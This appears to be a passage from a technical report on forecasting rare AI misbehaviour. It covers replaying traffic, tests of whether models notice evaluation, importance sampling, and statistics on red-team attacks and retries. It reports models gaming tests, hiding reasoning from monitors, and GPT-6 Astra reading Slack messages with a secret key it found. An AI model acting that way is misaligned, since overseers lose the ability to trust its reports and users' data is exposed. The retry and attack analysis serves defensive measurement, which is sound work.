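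The simulation may still be better than the old rates, because the score gives most weight to common categories and a few of them decided the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted almost as heavily for it. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it worsened the average more than the 21-fold error did because fabricated facts are much more common.

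OpenAI's summary emphasizes the categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, because those matter most to a release decision. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the old rates in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the old rates are bound to be wrong for categories chosen for their large changes, and nobody can identify those categories before release. If a forecast differs sharply from the old rate, the developer still has to decide whether the model has changed or the simulation is faulty.

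Old rates cannot reveal a new kind of misbehavior, a weakness that no scoring rule captures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, it found the behavior. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misbehavior above about 3 in 100,000 replies, and the audit of its real traffic found none. However, calculator hacking was the only new misbehavior the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the whole period, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer.

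These comparisons all use OpenAI's own models, traffic and graders, and as of December 2026 no other developer appears to have published a similar check. Outsiders can replay public chats instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took this approach, with larger errors.

### Where the errors come from

After release, a developer can find out why a forecast missed by replaying the new model's own traffic with the new model. If r(new → old) is the original forecast, r(new → new) is the rate in this second replay and r(new) is the rate in real use, then

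r(new → old) / r(new) = [r(new → old) / r(new → new)] · [r(new → new) / r(new)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on two sets of prefixes, so it isolates the change in what users ask. The second compares the same model on simulated and real traffic of the same kind, so it isolates the fidelity of the simulation. Because the factors multiply, errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If a poor simulation halved the rate and outdated prefixes raised it by half, the forecast would be only 25% too low.

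For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect simulation, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software ChatGPT uses. Tools are a more lasting problem because the results of a web search, for example, may have changed since the original conversation.

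This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. But the evidence comes from only one release, and users probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2.

### A rate that moves after release

A forecast also needs a defined period. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with the rates from 7 to 21 days after release. The choice of period matters because rates often changed more from week to week within one release than they did between releases, although the largest changes came with new models.

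Some of this weekly variation must be chance. About 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 over seven weeks would average fewer than 30,000 a week. A misbehavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would then appear about three times in a week's sample, but could easily appear once or five times.

Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from long periods, which cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes. Their later analysis suggests the most recent conversations might have worked better. A developer could update the forecast shortly before release, but a rate measured over two weeks would still be a poor target for a forecast meant to hold for a year.

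### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test underestimates how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose it recognizes a share a of the test cases, misbehaves at rate h₁ in those and misbehaves at rate h₀ in the rest. The test then measures

a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₀.

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its real rate is h₀. If a model recognized 27% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, its measured rate would be 27% too low. If it recognized 99%, the measured rate would be a hundredth of the real one. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that believes its actions have no real consequences may be careless. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some behavioral tests.

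Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare real conversations, replays and conventional tests. They first asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. Other copies then searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how it was being graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

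| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Conventional tests are easy to recognize, often just from an exam-style format or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replays contain messages that real people wrote, so they lack these clues. When the model mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

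The similar figures for replays and real use are good evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely treated a replay as a test. They don't prove that it could never tell the two apart, because the detector was asked to recognize tests in general, not to compare a replay with real use. Small differences might still reveal a replay, such as a tool that fails or earlier replies in another model's style. According to one reply in an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last read it, lead models to mention being tested, and this happens in both real and simulated use.

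Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may reflect Astra's general tendency to comment on tests, even in real use. The card also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use, which is more reassuring.

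In this replay, monitors flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, Astra found a service's secret key while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance, and voiced suspicion does not explain it either. Even if all 34 flags came from tasks where Astra voiced no suspicion, its rate in those tasks would be only about 0.07%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

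Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If Astra sometimes recognized a replay without writing this down, researchers could not identify the affected tasks and remove them to correct the measured rate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced a similar problem when it tested Astra. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

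### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. It reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. A developer usually can't restore every system to its state at the time of the original task. An unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or damage files during testing.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, chosen at random from those for which the complete state of the code was available. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

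- the original record of the task, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result and earlier failures could recur
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulating model could run commands that did not need outside systems
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two versions of the end of each task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

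A simulation can look realistic and still give an inaccurate rate. A stronger judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed, and a rare misbehavior might depend on a detail that looks unimportant in most tasks. As a more direct test of accuracy, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehavior were roughly within the margin of error of those in real use. The original record is less useful when a new model approaches the task differently, so the simulation is probably least reliable where the new model's behavior has changed most.

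The simulation indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has since applied the method to GPT-5.6, for both ChatGPT and internal traffic. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, many of the findings about GPT-5.6 Sol came from replays, including the finding that it went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did.

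### The floor near one in 200,000

The limit of these experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages because the researchers had roughly 200,000 conversations for each model before GPT-5.4. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

Detecting a misbehavior is easier than forecasting its rate. The replays would have to contain about 24 cases on average for the error from chance alone to stay within 1.5× in 95% of forecasts. With 200,000 replays, that requires a rate of about 12 per 100,000. Six of the 20 categories, including self-harm and extremism, were rarer than this under GPT-5.4. Even a perfect simulation with unchanged traffic would often have missed their rates by more than the median error.

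More replays make it possible to detect rarer failures, and they require computing power instead of human work, apart from any checking of the grader. But for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays would have only a 10% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. The developer could also have the model answer each prefix many times, which would help with prefixes that sometimes lead to harm but would not find dangerous requests missing from the sample.

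The limit is higher still for the serious misbehavior in coding tasks. Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at OpenAI's highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With no flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three puts the rate below about 55 per million, assuming that the monitor would have caught any such case and that the model did not behave differently because it suspected a test.

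### Prompts that no past log contains

People use a more capable model for things they would not have tried with the old one. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant replays last week's traffic with a new model and forecasts a harm rate of 1.6 per million. The new model can also manage a user's bank account, and after release, requests to do this replace 2% of ordinary messages. If the model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 banking requests, they add 2.0 per million and the real rate is 3.6, more than twice the forecast. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

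Adversarial users can cause a similar error even when the product's features stay the same. An old log contains attempts that people developed against the old model. Suppose those attempts succeed on the new model once in 200 tries, as the forecast assumes, but within a month people find wordings that succeed once in 20. If adversarial messages remained at 0.01% of traffic, the harm rate would rise from 1.6 to 6.1 per million. The check on GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release, so it could not have detected changes that took longer.

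Williams and colleagues say that future traffic may also differ from past traffic because of new tools, world events, seasonal habits and changes in privacy settings. They warn that their results do not show that the method works after a sudden jump in model capabilities. Traffic can shift even between releases that are close together. OpenAI found more metagaming in its replay of internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier measurement for GPT-5.6, and attributed the increase to a change in the conversations.

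When a log lacks the relevant conversations, a developer can generate them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before release. The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration, and a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. But the developer has to guess what customers will ask and how often, so the estimated harm rate applies to an invented distribution of prompts. A batch of 100 is also far too small for rare harms, because finding no harmful outputs would rule out only rates above about 3%. Nubank uses the simulations to decide which versions to try, then measures outcomes with real customers.

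## How can a probability too small to sample directly be estimated?

Replaying past conversations is of little use for failures much rarer than one in 200,000 messages, because the replays seldom contain any. Drawing more samples soon becomes impractical. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 million, a developer would need a billion answers to that prompt to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value. Physicists and engineers developed methods for studying such rare events long before language models existed, and researchers have recently begun to adapt those methods to language models.

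Both the prompts users send and the model's answer to a given prompt can vary randomly. Some methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate its elicitation probability, p(x). Others draw prompts at random and estimate how often they trigger the event, usually with a model that always picks the most likely token.

### Sampling from a model that is more prone to harm

For a fixed prompt, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a second model, called the proposal. It is a version of the original model that they altered internally so that it gives harmful answers more often. The estimate is

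estimated p(x) = (1/N) · Σ B(oᵢ) · P(oᵢ) / Q(oᵢ), summed over N answers drawn from the proposal.

P(o) is the probability that the original model produces answer o, Q(o) is the probability that the proposal produces it, and B(o) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the same reweighting that corrects a skewed sample of logged messages. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the original can.

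The ideal proposal would be

Q*(o) = B(o) · P(o) / p(x).

The ideal proposal distribution would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every answer would then have a weight of p(x), so a single draw would give the correct result. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains p(x), the unknown probability being estimated, but a good proposal should approximate it.

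Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. The squared standard error, as a share of p(x)², is

(1/N) · [(1 − h)/h + d/h],

where h is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful. The quantity d measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful answers, and it is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. With h at 50%, d at zero and 500 answers, the standard error would be 4.5% of p(x). For a probability of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling would need 5 million answers to do as well.

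Real proposals save much less sampling. In tests on five small open models, Angell and colleagues matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, which suggests that uneven weights removed most of the possible gain. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the proposal makes every token of a harmful answer 5% more likely, a 100-token answer becomes about 130 times as likely and a 300-token answer about 2.3 million times as likely. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by letting the original model finish answers that the proposal has begun, which makes the ratio for each later token exactly 1. They also choose the proposal's settings to make it as close to the ideal as possible. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven.

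They report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. This gives only an order of magnitude. If the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, 500 answers are equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 direct ones, which would contain at most one harmful answer on average.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 directly sampled answers to each question. The comparison included only questions with at least one harmful answer among those samples, which was 74% of the questions for Llama-3.1-8B. A question with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if a harmful answer turned up by chance, and its sampled rate would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the estimates, such as 1 in 8 million for one question to Llama and 5 in a trillion for one to Phi-4, are far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

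Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Their method trains the proposal and, unlike Angell and colleagues' method, needs no examples of the event to start with. They studied more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular token, in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough, and on the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

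### Harmful answers that the proposal rarely gives

A proposal can produce many harmful answers but few of the kind that the original model produces most often. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The original model gives harmful answers as plain instructions with a probability of 4 in 100,000 and as part of a story with a probability of 6 in 100,000. The proposal gives harmful plain instructions in 40% of its answers but harmful stories in only 1 in 100,000.

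Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 400 would be harmful instructions, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. In 99% of such samples, no harmful story would appear, and the estimate would be about 4 in 100,000, less than half the true value. The calculated standard error would be only about 4% of the estimate, so the result would look precise. In the other 1% of samples, one harmful story would appear, and its weight of 6 would raise the estimate to about 0.6%, 60 times the true value. The estimates would average to the correct value over many samples, but a developer normally has only one sample.

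Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and warn that the observed weights can't rule it out. The answers that the proposal rarely produces have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear in the sample. In a toy example, most of their samples missed the poorly covered region and gave a severe underestimate of how uneven the weights were.

Drawing half of the answers from the original model would limit the damage by capping every answer's weight at 2. But 1,000 answers from this mixture would have only a 3% chance of including one of the stories.

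A better remedy is to have the proposal favor a broader set of behaviors than the harm itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. The proposal could favor all attempts to delete data, including those that fail for lack of permission. The failed attempts waste samples but do not bias the estimate. A proposal that favored only one way of deleting data could miss the others. The developer still needs to know roughly what the failure would look like.

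### Changing one answer step by step

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics that needs no second model. They give each answer a score s(o) for the property of interest and define a tilted distribution:

P_λ(o) = P(o) · e^(−λ · s(o)) / Z(λ).

λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add to 1. A negative λ favors answers with high scores. To sample from the tilted distribution, the software cuts an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change using a rule based on the score. After enough steps, the answers follow that distribution. The researchers repeat this with several values of λ and combine the results, using weights that undo the tilt.

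*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested the technique on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The model continued the start of a story about a rhinoceros, and one of the scores measured how hard the continuation was to read. Direct sampling of 4.2 million stories produced few or none with extreme scores, while the tilted samples covered the whole range with a similar amount of computing. According to the paper's conference summary, 8 million generations were enough to study stories with properties expected once in a hundred trillion samples. Many of the hardest stories to read were highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

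Direct sampling cannot confirm an estimate of one in a hundred trillion. Dorman and colleagues compared their full results with those from half as many steps, and for some extreme scores the difference was nearly as large as the estimate itself. They conclude that the estimates for extreme scores are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

Harmful answers are harder to target than unreadable ones. Every story has a readability score, so the sampler can move gradually from easy texts to difficult ones. But two different refusals both count as completely harmless, so their scores can't guide the sampler toward harmful answers. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a property that is usually absent needs a smoothly varying substitute. The method also explores by small changes, so it can miss an isolated group of answers. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities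 below about 1 in 100,000, it found no cases.

### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri propose blending the original model with a less safe version. A parameter α sets the original model's share of the blend, from 0 (only the less safe version) to 1 (only the original). For each token, the software combines the two models' scores in these proportions and picks a token from the result. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extrapolate to α = 1. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α increases.

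Suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. Extrapolating this trend to α = 1 gives a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the rate instead fell about 32-fold with each further 0.1, the true rate would be 1 in a million, and the estimate would be ten times too high. More samples would not correct this error, whereas importance sampling approaches the right answer as the sample grows.

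Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well the extrapolated rates separated requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. This test measures only how well the estimates rank requests, so it doesn't show how accurate the rates are. The score would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

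The method also outperformed importance sampling, but the researchers used the less safe model as the proposal and did not tune it the way Angell and colleagues tuned theirs. The researchers acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

### Why one prompt is not enough

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama answered one question harmfully 1 time in 8 million, but it answered the riskiest of 25 paraphrases harmfully 28% of the time. If users chose equally often among the 25 paraphrases, that one alone would raise the average probability to at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the figure for the original wording.

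The fixed-prompt methods help more with estimating a harm rate when elicitation probabilities are similar across messages. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 adversarial messages from its log, and the harm rate among such messages is 0.9%. If every message has an elicitation probability of 0.9%, grading one answer to each gives a standard error of 33% of the rate, and knowing the probabilities exactly removes all of that error. But the same rate could come from 1% of messages with a probability of 90% and 99% with a probability of zero. Knowing every probability exactly would then only reduce the standard error from 33% to 31% of the rate, because the estimate depends mostly on how many of the dangerous messages are in the sample.

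The paraphrase results suggest that real traffic is closer to the second case, at least for openly harmful requests. The developer would then gain more from finding the few dangerous prompts than from studying each prompt in detail.

### Searching for rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random prompt leads to a rare output. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and prompts made of tokens drawn independently, for example from English words or Python code. The rare event was that one chosen token became the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct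 sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

One group of methods searches for prompts that cause the event by drawing them from a new distribution that favors tokens likely to raise the target's score. It then weights each prompt by its original probability divided by its probability under the new distribution. The simpler version treats every position in the prompt separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. The simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

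The second group, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations (its internal numerical values) on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the target, without having to find a prompt that does so. The better of the two versions splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent.

Suppose the event requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme for 1 prompt in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 prompts would contain each extreme about 6.6 times but almost certainly not both in the same prompt. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have both extremes. The resulting estimate is 1 in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. If the two extremes occur together less often than independence implies, the estimate is too high.

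Prompt search gave the best results in these tests, followed by the version that recombines activations. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation, which they illustrate with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that thoroughly scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if the outputs are treated as random. A harmful behavior with a trigger that no search can find would present the same difficulty.

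### When the scoring rule decides the winner

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e against the true probability t with the formula

loss = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that anyone using these methods in practice would not have the true probabilities.

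Parulekar and Liu re-evaluated the methods using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. For the rarest events, the prompt searches often found nothing and returned zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for these events.

They also introduced a method that moves through the space of possible activations in stages, each closer to the region where the model outputs the target token. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

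A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. Someone choosing which of many possible failures to investigate first would do better with the more accurate method. Neither method guarantees an upper limit on the probability. The staged method assumes a distribution of activations and can reach combinations that no actual text would produce. The reference values were also uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of about 48% of the estimate.

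### Breaking a rare event into common steps

Moving in stages works because a small probability can be the product of several larger ones. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an answer of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those gets more than 5,000, and one in ten of those gets more than 20,000. The probability of an answer longer than 20,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each of the three larger probabilities can be estimated with a modest sample.

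RARETRAP, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced, applies this idea to prompts. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. To study very long answers, it takes these steps:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that get the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
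2. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer also passes the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Keep the 100 with the longest answers, raise the threshold and repeat.
4. Once at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length, multiply their share by 0.1 for every threshold passed.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached the target of 20,000, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling would have found about one such answer in the same number. If all the prompts in each group were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 queries to be as precise. The real error is larger because most of the later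 prompts are variations on a few earlier ones.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

Eshra and colleagues used artificial prompts, which their software made by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model changed some of the estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. The researchers say their results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

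Length suits the method because answers can be long to varying degrees. For harmful content, a grader would have to recognize intermediate degrees of harm. The grader that Angell and colleagues used for harmful questions has only five levels, so many answers would tie, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates. Selecting for milder harms may also fail to lead to the serious ones. If mildly rude answers and instructions for a serious crime come from different kinds of prompts, searching for ruder and ruder answers will not find the instructions.

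### From the laboratory to real traffic

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also estimated rare failure rates using only the model's answers. They wrote math problems with interchangeable names and numbers, then learned which values tended to cause mistakes. On one type of problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. They sampled error-prone problems more often and reweighted the results to correct for this, which required up to 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling.

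Most of the savings were less than tenfold, and the largest depended on a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem. With only four answers, the saving on the same problems almost disappeared. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves those that a prompt causes consistently. A chatbot usually gives a user one answer, so savings are likely to be smaller for ordinary chatbot failures.

| Method | What varies | What the tester needs | What the tests measured |
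|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | The model's weights | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts |
| Yang and colleagues | Answer | The model's weights | Particular tokens and other properties of text |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | The ability to rewrite an answer from any point | Readability and probability of stories |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answer | Token scores from two models | Compliance with harmful requests |
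| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Gradients or activations | One chosen next token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Activations | One chosen next token |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompt | Answers and a formula for the prompts | Wrong answers to math problems |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Answers | Very long or repetitive answers |

The methods tested on harmful answers all keep the prompt fixed. Methods that vary the prompt have measured other things, on prompts that users did not write. The need for weights or activations is mainly an obstacle for outsiders, since a developer has full access to its own model.

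To reweight prompts, a tester has to know how likely each one is in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate the probability of each of their prompts because they drew every token independently, but nobody has a formula for the probability of real messages. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the source of prompts, and Angell and colleagues propose a model of ordinary users. The estimate would then depend on how well that model imitates real users. If it produced adversarial messages half as often as the invented assistant's users send them, even a perfect method would give a harm rate of 1.6 per million instead of 2.1.

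A developer can avoid this problem by drawing prompts from its own log, but long answers create another problem. Angell and colleagues tested models that answer once without reasoning first. They explain how to extend their formula to written reasoning and longer conversations, but the weight then becomes a product over every token of the reasoning or every turn. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task, so small differences between the two models could compound and make the weights too uneven to use.

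Grading errors also remain a problem. Suppose the original model almost always refuses a prompt and the proposal refuses it half the time. Among 1,000 answers from the proposal, about 500 would be refusals, with an average weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags 1 refusal in 10,000, there is about a 5% chance that it flags one of these, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. For a prompt with a true probability of 1 in 10 million, the estimate would then be about 20,000 times too high. People should therefore check every flagged answer with a large weight, which is feasible because there will be few.

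The estimates for harmful answers describe models without filters, but importance sampling can also account for filters. The developer would run each sampled answer through the product's filters and set B(o) to 1 only if the answer is harmful and gets past them. The result would estimate the chance that a user who sends this prompt receives a harmful answer. The proposal would then have to cover the harmful answers that the filters miss, which may be quite different from the harmful answers the proposal produces most often.

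## What can red-teaming say about the worst cases in deployment?

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. Testers usually summarize the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Red-teamers search for dangerous prompts that a random sample of traffic would almost never contain, so their results are useful for studying worst cases but are a poor guide to how often those cases occur in deployment.

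### From an attack success rate to a harm rate

An attack success rate describes only the attacks in the test. A developer who wants the harm rate also has to know how much real traffic resembles those attacks:

harm rate = s · A + (1 − s) · r,

where A is the attack success rate, s is the share of real messages that resemble the attacks, and r is the harm rate among all other messages. The test measures A but neither s nor r.

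Suppose professional red-teamers succeed in 20% of their attempts against the invented assistant, and 0.01% of the messages it receives in deployment are adversarial. If all the adversarial messages were as effective as the professionals' attacks, they would add 20 harmful outputs per million messages. If only one message in a million were that effective, those messages would add 0.2 per million. The assistant's adversarial messages actually succeed 1 time in 100, so they add 1 per million. This figure can't be calculated from the red-teamers' 20% success rate alone.

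Outsiders have little data on how closely test attacks resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared vocabulary, the test requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The test requests therefore do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Developers can search their own logs for attacks, but they will count only the ones they recognize.

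A test in which every attack fails has the same limitation. If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the two sets Kaur examined, the harm rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. As Kaur points out, this result alone does not limit the harm rate in deployment, because the model could fail constantly on a kind of message the test left out. Setting a limit requires an assumption about how deployment traffic relates to the test requests. If adversarial messages make up 0.01% of traffic and work no better than the test requests, they add at most 0.57 harmful outputs per million messages.

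### What retries do to a small probability

Many tests give each attack one attempt, but a real user can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
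| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A prompt that fails 99 times out of 100 is therefore almost certain to work for someone who can automate a thousand attempts.

The formula applies to a single request, and using it with an average over many requests can give badly wrong answers. For example, suppose one attack method has a 1% chance of success on each of 100 harmful requests, while a second has a 50% chance on four of them and no chance on the other 96, for an average of 2%. With one attempt per request, the second method looks twice as effective. With 100 attempts per request, the first succeeds on about 63 requests and the second on four. Using the second method's 2% average, the formula would predict 87.

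Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed with more attempts. An attack that makes small random changes to a prompt succeeded less often than another method on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

To predict the effect of many retries, Feng and colleagues describe the spread of success probabilities across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The number α is small when many requests have a probability close to zero. A test with n attempts per request therefore gives a forecast for N attempts:

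1 − success rate at N ≈ (1 − success rate at n) · (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and α were 0.3, about 70% would succeed within 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values are specific to the chosen set of requests and may differ for another set. The formula also treats attempts as independent, so a person who learns from each refusal may improve faster than it predicts.

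### Why success rates from different studies are hard to compare

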